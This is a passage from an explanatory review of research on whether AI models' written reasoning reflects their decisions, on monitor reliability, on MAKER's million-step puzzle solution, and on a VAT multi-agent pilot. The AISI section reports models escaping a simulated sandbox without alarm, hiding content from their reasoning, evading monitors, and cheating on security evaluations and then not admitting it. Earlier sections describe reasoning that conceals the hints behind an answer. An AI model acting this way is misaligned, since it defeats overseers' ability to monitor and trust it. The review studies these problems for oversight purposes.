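The steps explain the answer well because the answer depends on them, but this dependence also means that errors in the steps can make the answer wrong. If Paramore's date is wrong in the record, an answer that follows from the record will be wrong too, while a model that largely ignores its own reasoning may still choose correctly. An inserted mistake changed the answer three and a half times as often under factored decomposition as under chain of thought. For a high-stakes decision, this greater dependence is an improvement only if a person or program catches wrong steps. Santos later measured the effect of such errors by inserting a wrong record into a tax pipeline.

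Even under factored decomposition, the model's answers did not always depend on its reasoning steps. When the researchers read the altered reasoning, they found that over two-thirds of the samples contained errors that should almost certainly have led to a different answer. They conclude that their figures understate the true sensitivity, since the remaining samples gave the model no reason to change its answer. But under factored decomposition the model changed its answer only one time in three, so it kept its answer in about half of the cases where the errors should have changed it. Under chain of thought, it did so in roughly six out of seven.

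The measures also give mixed results for chain-of-thought decomposition, the middle method. It looks far more faithful than chain of thought when the researchers insert a mistake, slightly more faithful when they truncate the reasoning, and less faithful when the user suggests an answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues rank it above chain of thought overall, based on a simple average of the measures on a common scale, and they make no claim about which measure matters most. A designer who worries mainly about hidden influences, such as a user's suggested answer, would rank it last.

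The researchers acknowledge that they had no access to the model's real reasoning and tested only one model on four sets of questions. Those questions had two to five fixed options, whereas a loan file or a tax return comes with no list of possible answers, and a mistake in one can be an omission. They built their prompts by fixing failures as they appeared, such as subquestions that could not stand alone, so a designer with a new task would have to repeat that work. No one in the study used the reasoning to catch an error, and the researchers say that faithful reasoning has yet to be shown to help detect bad behaviour.

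### Hints that reasoning models leave out

Most leading models since 2025 are reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. Researchers have mostly tested their faithfulness with a variant of the suggested-answer test. They put a hint in the question, select the cases where the hint changed the answer, and count how often the written reasoning mentions it.

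In April 2025 Anthropic found that when a hint swayed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). *Lie to Me* (2026) put the figure for DeepSeek R1 at 74.8 per cent. It suggests three reasons for the gap: its hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since, and its judge accepted a broader range of wording as a mention. Because results for the same model can differ this much, the figure is a poor basis for comparing models across studies. Still, even at 74.8 per cent, about a quarter of the swayed answers came with reasoning that did not mention the hint.

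Some researchers think the count is misleading. According to Exame, Zaman and Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them by name. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other measures. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that methods that improve faithfulness on one measure may not improve it on another.

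Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, separate two faults that these arguments tend to mix up. An explanation is incomplete if it omits something that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites something that did not. They illustrate incompleteness with an experiment by Matton and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5 chose between a man of 54 and a woman of 26 for a nursing job. Over 100 trials it preferred the woman 74 per cent of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it preferred the other candidate, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time. It never gave gender as a reason. Its explanations cited problem-solving skills in one version and life experience in the other, and each reads sensibly on its own.

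A reviewer could not have found the fault by reading a single decision, however carefully. It became visible only when someone changed the file and reran the model.

### Steps the model does not need

Newer studies tend to find that written reasoning is more reliable when the model needs it to reach the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies that found this, and a third in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) measured how often individual steps were necessary for the answer when 16 leading models judged the sentiment of short texts and solved school mathematics problems. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, steps were necessary less than 18 per cent of the time. Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, relied on their steps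 more.

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful of these studies for agent designers. It tested filled-in forms such as rubrics and checklists, which resemble the records an agent pipeline keeps, rather than free-flowing text. Such forms are attractive because a doctor or teacher can correct one entry and expect the final decision to reflect the correction.

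The researchers chose tasks in which a fixed rule gives the right decision for any set of entries in the form. In one, the model marked chemistry answers by ticking six to eight weighted items and then giving a score. In another, it checked a claim by answering up to seven yes-or-no subquestions and then giving a verdict. After it had finished, the researchers changed an entry and asked the model for the decision again.

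On the claims, the verdict matched the model's own subanswers 72 per cent of the time, averaged over twelve models, but it matched both before and after the edit only 49 per cent of the time. The models judged 82 per cent of claims correctly without the subquestions, so they could reach a verdict without relying on the subanswers, and often did. On the chemistry scores, where a model has to add up the items, the strongest models followed the edited form much better. In a third task, predicting the output of a short program, the largest model's answer matched its own step-by-step trace 74 per cent of the time, but matched both before and after the edit only 16 per cent of the time. The trace seems to have mattered less when the model was better at the task.

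The models were also more likely to follow an edit that introduced an error into a correct form than one that fixed an incorrect form. A reviewer who corrects a wrong entry may therefore get the same wrong decision again.

Stronger instructions helped only a little. The problem largely disappeared when the model passed the form to an external tool that computed the decision, because the form was then the only input to the rule. This is an easy fix when the decision is a fixed function of the findings, as with a fee schedule. A loan recommendation that requires weighing findings against each other has no such rule. The models in the study were also well behind the leading ones, and the researchers switched off reasoning mode in those that had it.

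### What the UK institute found in 2026

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body in the British government, studies written reasoning for a different purpose. It wants to know whether a monitor, often another model, would catch an agent that did something wrong. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it works as intended. The primer lists financial services among the high-stakes settings where monitorability matters.

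*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, argues that reasoning doesn't need to be fully faithful for most practical purposes, since a reader may spot trouble even when the reasoning leaves some things out. It also found that monitors that read the reasoning did better than monitors that saw only actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor.

On 2 December 2026, AISI published the results of its pre-release tests of new models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some of them faster than they had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems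 that earlier models could solve this way would take the student about six minutes.

This advance came sooner than forecasters had expected. The forum post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives its writers' earlier median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, that models would pass seven minutes by 2028. They now estimate 15 to 40 minutes for Astra on a broader set of tasks, though the model had nearly reached the limit of what their test could measure.

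The six-minute and 40-minute figures matter to a reviewer because they bear on whether a model has to write out its working. A model that has to do so leaves a trace of how it solved the problem, but one that can solve the problem unaided may write anything or nothing. Most subtasks in a fine-grained pipeline, such as comparing a debt with an income, are far easier than 40 minutes of competition mathematics, so an agent can produce the result without writing the reason it attaches.

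AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute gives no figure for how often this happens without such instructions in ordinary use. In tests where a monitor read only the agent's actions, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can do, without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out, against less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it succeeded in about 16 per cent of all runs. The tests used a pre-release version without safeguards and the weakest of the simulated sandboxes.

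More text does not always help the monitor. Exame describes an AISI test in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of GPT-6 Astra breaking rules in a security simulation. The reviewer missed 19 per cent of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation does not include the number of records or explain why the reviewer missed more. Perhaps a plausible account of an action makes it look acceptable. AISI also warns that models from the same family may share blind spots, which would make their errors correlated. The result conflicts with *Monitoring Monitorability*, which reports that access to reasoning generally helps monitors. Together, the two results suggest that the benefit depends on which model wrote the reasoning and which model reads it.

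Agents also decide how much to write about each action. In AISI tests described in Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), all five models tried to cheat, and some wrote hardly any reasoning at the step where they did so. A pipeline that requires an output for every subtask guarantees that there is something to read for each step, though not that the text is accurate.

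In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects the decline to continue as models become more capable. Better base models reason better without writing their reasoning down, and reinforcement learning can increase their control over what they write. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misconduct that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

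### No direct repeat on newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the three-way comparison of 2023 on a current model. Several come close to one part of it.

Listing steps in one context can reduce bias when the steps target it, although the general subquestions of 2023 did not. *SWAY* (2026) gave models a worked chain of five reasoning steps designed to counter the user's influence, all in a single context, and this brought sycophancy close to zero in most of them. Telling the models to disregard the user's premise had no effect or made sycophancy worse. The near-zero scores call for some caution, since a model that always gave the same answer would also score near zero. One model, Claude Haiku, overcorrected and leaned against the user.

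*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) found a different benefit of splitting questions. It helped models indicate when they lacked the facts to answer, which a loan officer could use, though it did not supply those facts. The experiments used decompositions that people had checked by hand, because weaker models were less reliable at writing their own.

Luo and colleagues discuss factored decomposition directly and think it leaves a hole. Each subquestion can carry a hidden influence with it. In the nursing example, the subquestion "How suitable is this 54-year-old man as a nurse?" would take the candidate's gender into the fresh context, and isolation would achieve nothing. Their own method goes after the influence itself:

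1. The model answers and explains.
2. A second model finds every piece of information in the question that the explanation did not credit, and deletes it.
3. The first model answers the shortened question in a new context.

They tested this on Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, two small models from 2026, using questions where a hint had changed the answer. They measured how closely the credit the explanations gave each piece of information matched its influence, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The score rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma. Telling the models to ignore the user's opinion raised it only to 0.48 and 0.57.

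Like factored decomposition, this method works by withholding information, and has the same weakness. If the first explanation of a loan decision overlooked the contract's end date, the second model would delete the date from the file. The final explanation would then be complete, but the decision would be worse. The method suits cases where information the model leaves out of its explanation should not affect the decision, such as gender in hiring.

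The two advantages of factored decomposition would probably not hold up equally well with newer models. Keeping an influence out of a context should work for a model of any ability. But the final answer may well depend less on the subanswers now, because the step that combines them also receives the original question, which a 2026 model can often answer without them. The verdicts in the study by Somov and colleagues suggest this too. Repeating the factored decomposition experiment would require questions hard enough that a current model cannot skip the subquestions, which rules out elementary science. It would also require a version in which the last step receives only the subanswers, to separate the effect of splitting a question from the effect of hiding it.

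## A puzzle of a million moves

Splitting questions into isolated subquestions lowered accuracy by a few points in Radhakrishnan and colleagues' experiments. Splitting can also raise accuracy, because a small subtask takes little compute to repeat and its answers are easy to compare. The strongest such result comes from MAKER, a system built mostly at Cognizant AI Lab. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used it to complete a puzzle of 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

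The puzzle is the Towers of Hanoi, which starts with a stack of disks on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes at least 2^D − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum. Ten disks need 1,023 moves and twenty need 1,048,575.

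The puzzle became a well-known test of language models in 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. The best reasoning models of the time usually solved it with up to five or six disks, but with more disks their success rate fell to zero. Giving them the solution method hardly helped. Critics soon pointed out that the same models could write a short program that produced every move, even though they could not carry out the method themselves for long.

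### One move per call

MAKER never asks a model for the whole solution. An ordinary program runs the following loop:

1. It sends the model the rules, a two-line procedure, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model sees nothing else.
2. The model reasons briefly and returns one move and the position that results.
3. The program discards the reply if it is longer than 750 tokens (the words and word fragments that models process) or has the wrong format, and asks again. Meyerson and colleagues call this red-flagging.
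4. Every remaining reply is a vote for its exact combination of move and position. Voting continues until one combination is three votes ahead of every other.
5. The winning position goes into the prompt for the next move.

The prompt gives the model a procedure that leaves it little to decide. If the last move did not involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk to the next peg, going from the third peg back to the first. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disk.

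Meyerson and colleagues use red-flagging because a confused model tends to ramble. In one case, the model overlooked that disk 2 lay underneath disk 1, so it found three legal moves when there should have been one under the procedure. It then repeated itself until it reached the length limit. They discard such a reply instead of trying to extract an answer from it, which is practical because each reply covers a single move.

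### Why a lead of three is enough

If a model gets each move right with probability *p* and no errors are corrected, it gets all *s* moves right with probability p^s. If *p* were 0.998, or one error in 500 moves, the chance of solving ten disks would be 13 per cent, and of solving twenty about 10^−912.

A model's success rate can collapse abruptly even if its error rate per move stays constant, because the number of moves doubles with every disk. With one error in 1,000 moves, the success rate is 88 per cent for seven disks, 36 per cent for ten and under 2 per cent for twelve. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested models including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle and found sharp drops beyond a certain size. They interpret this as a sign that the models rely on brittle rules of thumb, but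 a small, constant error rate would also produce an abrupt collapse.

To see what voting does, assume that all wrong votes go to a single rival answer. This is the worst case, since wrong votes that are spread over several rivals do less harm. Let *k* be the required lead. Suppose *k* is 3 and the votes come in as right, wrong, right, right, right. The right answer wins. Swap every vote and the wrong answer wins instead. The first sequence has exactly *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1−p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. Every sequence that ends the vote has such a mirror image, so these are also the odds that the right answer wins. The probability of getting one move right is therefore

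1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)^k)

and the probability of getting all of them right is

(1 + ((1−p)/p)^k)^(−s)

With *p* = 0.998, the odds on a single reply are 499 to 1, and each additional vote of lead multiplies them by 499:

| Required lead *k* | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of solving 20 disks | Expected number of valid replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 500 | about 0 | 1.0 million |
| 2 | 1 in 249,000 | 1.5% | 2.1 million |
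| 3 | 1 in 124 million | 99.2% | 3.2 million |
| 4 | 1 in 62 billion | 99.998% | 4.2 million |

The cost rises in proportion to *k*, while the risk of error falls exponentially. Much longer tasks therefore need only slightly more voting. For thirty disks, which take over a billion moves, a lead of four would give a 98 per cent chance of success.

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues estimated the error rates of several models on random steps. They chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without a reasoning mode, because its expected total cost was by far the lowest among the commercial models. They calculated that a 95 per cent chance of success required a lead of three votes, and any error rate between about 1 in 4,500 and 1 in 270 would have given the same number. As the theory predicted, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially after the third round of voting, and all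 the moves were right. They would also have been right under a weaker rule, in which the first answer to get three votes wins.

### Longer calls cost more

Meyerson and colleagues also calculated what would happen if each call covered *m* moves instead of one. Two replies would then support the same answer only if they agreed on all *m* moves. A flawless reply has probability p^m, which shrinks exponentially as *m* grows, and flawed replies mostly go wrong in different places. The system would have to pay for more and more replies that match nothing. The expected cost is roughly

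c·s·k / (p^(m−1) · (2p−1))

where *c* is the price of generating one move. For *p* = 0.998 and the same *k*, calls of ten moves cost 2 per cent more than single moves, and calls of 100 moves cost 22 per cent more. Calls of 1,000 moves cost seven times as much, and calls of 10,000 moves about 500 million times as much.

The cost stays almost flat until a call contains hundreds of moves. The formula is therefore a strong argument against giving one agent the whole puzzle, but a weak one for splitting it into single moves. It also ignores the fixed cost of including the rules and the procedure in every call, so ten moves per call could even be cheaper than one. The case for single moves rests more on the claim that models make more errors as their context fills up.

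### Errors that repeat

The calculation assumes that the right answer is the most likely one at every step. Voting favours whichever answer the model gives most often. If the model gets one particular move right only 40 per cent of the time and always makes the same error when it is wrong, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of a right decision to 23 per cent, and a lead of ten lowers it to 2 per cent. One such move is enough to ruin the solution. The average error rate does not reveal this problem, because it can be very low even when the errors are concentrated on a few steps.

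Before the main run, Meyerson and colleagues had gpt-4.1-mini answer the same 10,000 random steps twice, and no step was wrong both times. This is only weak evidence that the errors are independent. At an error rate of about 1 in 1,000, we would expect only 0.01 steps to be wrong both times if errors were independent, so the test would probably have found none even if double errors were thirty times as common.

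The full run was large enough to show that errors were correlated. If they had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on one or two steps at most. The count was much higher when the program accepted long replies and repaired badly formatted ones. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 per cent of the time. They were so rare that discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, but discarding both long and badly formatted replies reduced the number of steps on which both votes were wrong.

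One step needed 18 rounds of voting, far more than any other. Disk 1 had just moved, and the only legal move that left it in place was to take disk 2 from the top of the third peg and put it on disk 13. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top. In the wrong replies that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model read the third peg's list from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. The right answer eventually won, and its lead kept growing in extra samples.

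Luck probably helped, since the two wrong candidates proposed the same move but wrote the resulting position differently, and their votes were counted separately. If only the move had counted, the vote would have been closer. Red-flagging could not catch either candidate, because both had an acceptable length and format. A few lines of code that check whether a larger disk sits on a smaller one would have rejected both.

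*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested the same approach on a puzzle whose steps vary more in difficulty. In Checkers Jumping, red and blue checkers on a single row have to swap sides by sliding and jumping. With 13 checkers of each colour this takes 195 moves, compared with MAKER's million. On the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong at most 8 per cent of the time at any step, so voting worked. On Checkers Jumping, it got most steps almost always right but a few wrong more than half the time. Voting one move at a time failed beyond 11 checkers of each colour, and more votes did not help. For GPT-5.2 with 17 checkers of each colour, even a unanimous vote among 17 replies would often have been wrong.

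Their remedy was to ask the model for more moves per call when its replies for a move disagree. The model writes out the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, and the system votes on the move where these sequences overlap. With this method, o4-mini solved the puzzle with 13 checkers a side in 76 per cent of runs, using almost five times as many tokens as simple voting. Different models had trouble with different steps, so mixing models might also help.

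The comparison is not quite fair to MAKER, because the voting system that Pushkin and Abbé tested had no red-flagging. In the errors they show, the model dropped a checker from a long row of identical ones or added one. MAKER's format check for the Towers of Hanoi requires every disk to appear exactly once, and an equivalent check for checkers would have rejected these boards. Their experiment shows that voting cannot fix a repeated error, but a simple rule check might.

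### Judging a share or a diagnosis

MAKER needs four conditions, and the Towers of Hanoi meets them almost perfectly. Picking a share and diagnosing a patient meet them only in part:

| Condition | Move in the puzzle | Score for a share | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can specify the steps in advance | Yes, in two lines | Only for routine parts, such as calculating ratios | For common complaints with clear guidelines |
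| One right answer, which replies can match exactly | Yes | No, and 66 may be as defensible as 71 | Often, once different names for a disease count as the same |
| The right answer is the likeliest | At every step of the run | Nobody can tell at the time | Doubtful for rare diseases that resemble common ones |
| Errors are mostly independent | Mostly, after red-flagging | Unlikely, since every reply relies on the same data | Unlikely if the file is misleading or incomplete |

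The last condition is the hardest to repair. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rephrasing the prompt between votes, which could help when a particular wording confuses the model, but not when the evidence is misleading. If a patient's file omits a drug that explains the symptoms, a hundred replies may agree on the wrong disease, and their agreement would make the diagnosis look more certain than it is. Giving each step minimal context increases this risk, as isolating subquestions did in the loan example, though a step in the puzzle needs only the current position and the last move.

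Some parts of these jobs meet the conditions, such as totalling an applicant's debts, though a calculator does that better. Voting is most useful for steps that have one definite answer but require reading, such as finding the end date in an employment contract. It does not protect the risky step of weighing the findings against each other.

Meyerson and colleagues have begun to drop the first condition. In a preliminary experiment on multiplication, agents proposed how to split each problem and voted on the proposals and the results. With enough votes, gpt-4.1-mini scored 100 per cent when multiplying two five-digit numbers and about 95 per cent with two six-digit numbers. This shows that a system can find its own steps in arithmetic, where every product has one exact answer.

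### Who would read a million steps?

MAKER leaves a complete record, and in one respect it is better evidence than the scores of the Japanese trading team. Each call sees only the position and move that won the previous vote, so these determine what happens next. The reasoning inside each reply is not evidence of this kind, because the program passes on only the move and the position.

No one could read all the replies. The shortest replies in the first round of voting had 256 tokens. Even at that length, one reply per move comes to about 270 million tokens, or roughly seven years of full-time reading, and the system collected at least three replies per move. From a single step, a reader can learn that disk 2 moved to the second peg because disk 1 had just moved and no other move was legal, but not why the procedure solves the puzzle. A person who wants to understand the solution is better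 off reading the two lines in the prompt.

The record is more useful for finding faults. A program can check every move against the rules, and a person can then look at the few that fail. A person can also look at the steps that needed many votes, such as the one that took 18 rounds. For a loan or a tax return, there may be no rulebook that a program can apply, so the main signal would be disagreement between replies. That signal misses every error on which the replies agree. Meyerson and colleagues argue that narrow steps make auditing and control easier, but they did not test whether people could audit such a system.

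### Long tasks in late 2026

The collapse at six disks occurred in early-2025 models that had to write out every move without tools. An agent that can run code would now write a program to solve the puzzle. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua et al., 2026) distinguishes a task's work, the number of operations it takes, from its depth, the number of times the agent has to read a result before it can decide what to do next. The million-move Towers of Hanoi has a depth of about one for an agent with a terminal. In the paper's audit, 94 per cent of the automatically generated tasks that models solved needed no more than three turns.

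Errors still compound in deep tasks. Huang and colleagues built 105 such tasks in real software environments, most with six segments, and ended each run at the first failed segment. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 88 per cent of the segments it reached, and GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller Chinese model, passed 74 per cent. Over six segments, their success rates were 47 and 16 per cent, almost exactly what multiplying the segment rates predicts. None of the six models tested completed half of the tasks, but the study did not test the strongest models of the time, such as Claude Fable 5.2.

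*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) measured how success declines as tasks get longer, using 10,664 runs by nine models on four kinds of artificial task. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the decline fitted a constant success rate per step better than a straight line or a sudden drop. Success fell most steeply when the agent had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time. Seven of the nine models always succeeded with two links, but with sixteen links the best success rate was 33 per cent and four models never succeeded.

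These results are weak evidence about the best agents of late 2026, because the models tested were old or small, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. The projections to longer tasks are also hard to follow. Mittal gives a mean reliability of 0.61 per step and projects 42 per cent success over eight steps, but 0.61^8 is about 2 per cent. Averaging separate curves for each model and task might explain the gap, since a few reliable combinations would raise the average.

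Two of the findings are relevant to MAKER. Accuracy per step fell from 58 per cent in the first third of long runs to 44 per cent in the last third, so errors were not independent. Early mistakes probably spoiled later steps. When Mittal shortened the context by passing on only a summary of the state and the recent history, performance declined faster. MAKER's short contexts work because the position of the disks contains everything that matters and has been checked by a vote, whereas an unchecked summary can lose information or pass on a mistake.

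Meanwhile, the length of tasks that agents can manage has grown quickly. The research organisation METR measures this length by how long a task takes a person. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66 hours. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) again noted in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that progress was getting harder to measure. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October.

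The agents are less dependable than such figures suggest. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20 to 24 per cent of the computer tasks that take under 45 minutes, and no model finished more than 10 per cent of those that take over two hours. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tried six models in November on real tasks at the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

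Length is only part of the reason. If a model failed at a constant rate per minute of work, the tasks it completes half the time would be about three times as long as those it completes 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR found that they were about eleven times as long (4 hours 49 minutes against 27 minutes), according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The model evidently fails some short tasks and completes some long ones, so its errors cluster in particular tasks, much as they cluster on a few steps in Checkers Jumping.

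Ordinary work is also more forgiving than the puzzle, where one wrong move ends the attempt. *MASIF* (2026) traced hidden errors in the steps of multi-agent systems and found that the agent responsible corrected the error within about a turn in 20 per cent of cases and worked around it in another 14 per cent. Such recovery requires a later step in which an agent can still notice the problem. But in the tax study, Santos found that the finest split moved most errors to the last step, which reconciles the other results.

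## Tax decisions divided among one to five agents

The tax study by Santos, a pilot published in August 2026, changes almost nothing except the number of agents. Either one agent makes all five decisions about value added tax (VAT), Europe's main sales tax, or two, three or five agents share them. The decisions, tools and kinds of written record are the same in every arrangement.

### One invoice, five decisions

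Suppose a consulting firm in Germany bills a company in France €10,000 for advice. According to the European Commission, the buyer's country normally taxes a service if the buyer is a business, and the seller's country taxes it if the buyer is a private person. France therefore taxes this advice. The German firm adds no VAT to the bill, and the French company accounts for the French tax itself under what a European Union factsheet calls the reverse charge procedure. The European Union's *VAT rules and rates* page lists standard rates of 20 per cent for France and 19 per cent for Germany, so the French company owes €2,000, which it can normally deduct later. If the buyer were a private person, the German firm would add €1,900 of German tax.

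Santos divides such a determination into five subtasks:

| Subtask | Question | Answer for this invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | What kind of goods or service is each line? | A general service |
| Jurisdiction | Which country's rules apply? | France, because the client is a registered business there |
| Rate lookup | What is the rate? | The French standard rate, 20% |
| Exemption check | Is the item exempt? | No |
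| Reverse-charge decision | Who owes the tax, and how much goes on the bill? | The client owes it, so €0 goes on the bill |

For each subtask, the system records the decision, the inputs it used and a reference to the rule. The jurisdiction decision depends on the classification. The rate and exemption decisions depend on both the classification and the jurisdiction, and the reverse-charge decision depends on all the earlier decisions.

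The rule engine, an ordinary program with simplified VAT rules for four countries and five product categories, supplies the correct answers. It generated 40 invented cases and the answer to every subtask. The agents never see these answers. Ten cases are domestic sales, ten are cross-border sales to registered businesses like the one above, ten are sales to consumers in which the customer's status changes the rate, and ten are invoices that mix goods and services. A run counts as correct only if every part of the final determination, from the country to the amount, matches the rule engine's answer.

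### Four partitions and a standalone agent

In four of the arrangements, an orchestrator, which is also an ordinary program, assigns the subtasks to agents that Santos calls workers. It checks each record as it arrives and can request the record again up to three times. All workers run on Claude Haiku 4.5, a low-cost Anthropic model from October 2025.

The baseline is a standalone agent with the same model and tools. It writes all five records at once and must redo all of them if a check fails. It differs from the one-worker arrangement only in lacking the orchestrator and record-by-record repairs. Santos tuned the standalone agent's prompt on eight separate cases to make it a strong baseline.

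| Arrangement | Division of the subtasks | Accuracy (95% interval) | Tokens per case | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone agent | All five together | 75.5% (66.5–84.0) | 11,899 | 11.8 s |
| One worker | All five together | 72.0% (62.5–81.0) | 11,317 | 12.1 s |
| Two workers | Classification and jurisdiction; the other three | 83.0% (75.0–91.0) | 14,590 | 15.8 s |
| Three workers | Classification; jurisdiction; the other three | 83.0% (74.5–91.5) | 13,591 | 16.7 s |
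| Five workers | One subtask each | 77.0% (68.5–85.5) | 15,845 | 18.4 s |

The middle arrangements did best, but the intervals overlap heavily. Each arrangement processed the same 40 invoices five times, so its 200 runs cover only 40 different invoices.

Santos committed to four statistical tests before looking at any results. Only one was significant on its own, with two workers beating one by 11 points (p = 0.043). Because running four tests makes a chance finding more likely, Santos had chosen a correction that multiplies the smallest p-value by four. This gives 0.17, so none of the tests was significant after correction. Santos had also decided that a middle arrangement would count as the best only if it clearly beat both extremes. Two workers led five by 6 points, but the interval ran from −0.5 to +12.5, so this condition failed too. Santos treats the result as inconclusive and estimates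 that a confirmation would need about 90 cases.

The best way to divide the work also seems to depend on the type of invoice. On domestic sales, a single worker was right 96 per cent of the time and beat every other arrangement. On cross-border sales to businesses, three workers were right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for one worker and 62 per cent for five. Each figure comes from only ten cases, so this is weak evidence.

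Adding more cases would do less to fix the other limits. The same program wrote the invoices and marked the answers, so the cases contain none of the vague descriptions and outdated registrations found in real accounts. Real rules also have many exceptions. For example, a service connected with a building falls under the tax rules of the country where the building stands. Santos tested only one model, and a stronger one might get nearly every case right and leave little for a better division of the work to improve. Santos also worked alone and found three faults in the test software, one of which had withheld the invoice amounts from the worker that had to calculate the tax. Santos disclosed the faults, repaired them and reran the affected parts, but no other team has repeated the work.

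### More agents or a larger budget?

Even if the middle arrangements do perform better, dividing the work may not be the reason. Two workers used 23 per cent more tokens per case than the standalone agent, which gave them more room for instructions and intermediate work. A single agent might do just as well with the same number of tokens.

Santos tested the prompt-budget explanation by giving the standalone agent a larger budget. The new prompt had a longer role description, three worked examples and an instruction to use a scratchpad. Accuracy rose by only one point, to 76.5 per cent, still 6.5 points behind the two workers. The interval for this difference ran from 16.5 points behind to 2.5 points ahead. By the rule Santos had fixed in advance, the two workers' gain therefore remains "consistent with a prompt-budget explanation". A second attempt with the same prompt scored 76.0 per cent.

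The point estimates favour the division of labour, since the extra tokens made almost no difference. But the test slightly disadvantaged the standalone agent, which used 13,230 tokens while the two workers used 14,590. Also, none of the eight tuning cases contained an exempt item, although about a fifth of the decisions in the real test concerned one.

In a separate part of the pilot, Santos made one call to the one-worker arrangement fail, so the worker had to start over. It then used 2.9 times as many tokens as usual and was right 88.0 per cent of the time, the best result in the study. Santos suggests that the extra attempts acted as fresh draws, from which the checks picked the good ones. This explanation is doubtful, because wrong determinations almost always passed the checks in the main experiment. The result was also unplanned. Still, it suggests that a wide agent can benefit from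 using more tokens in ways other than a longer prompt, and that these ways may be better.

The same confound affects many comparisons between one agent and several. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) examined 123 comparisons from nine published studies in which a multi-agent system had beaten a single agent that answered once. In 53 of these, the advantage disappeared when the single agent could answer several times and combine the answers. In one of the studies, averaged over 14 combinations of model and test, a single answer was right 67.0 per cent of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5 per cent, and a simple majority vote over five independent answers 74.7 per cent. Those five answers were the opening round of the debate, so the discussion that followed had lowered the accuracy.

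Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes that researchers credit a multi-agent system with a gain only if it beats a baseline that used at least as many resources. By that standard, the two-worker system's lead in the tax pilot would not count even if it were significant, because the enlarged standalone agent fell 9.3 per cent short of the two workers' budget.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems*, give a theoretical reason to expect no gain. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything that a single agent can see, and *M* the messages that agents pass on after reading *C*. Since the messages derive from *C* alone, they cannot contain more information about the answer:

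I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

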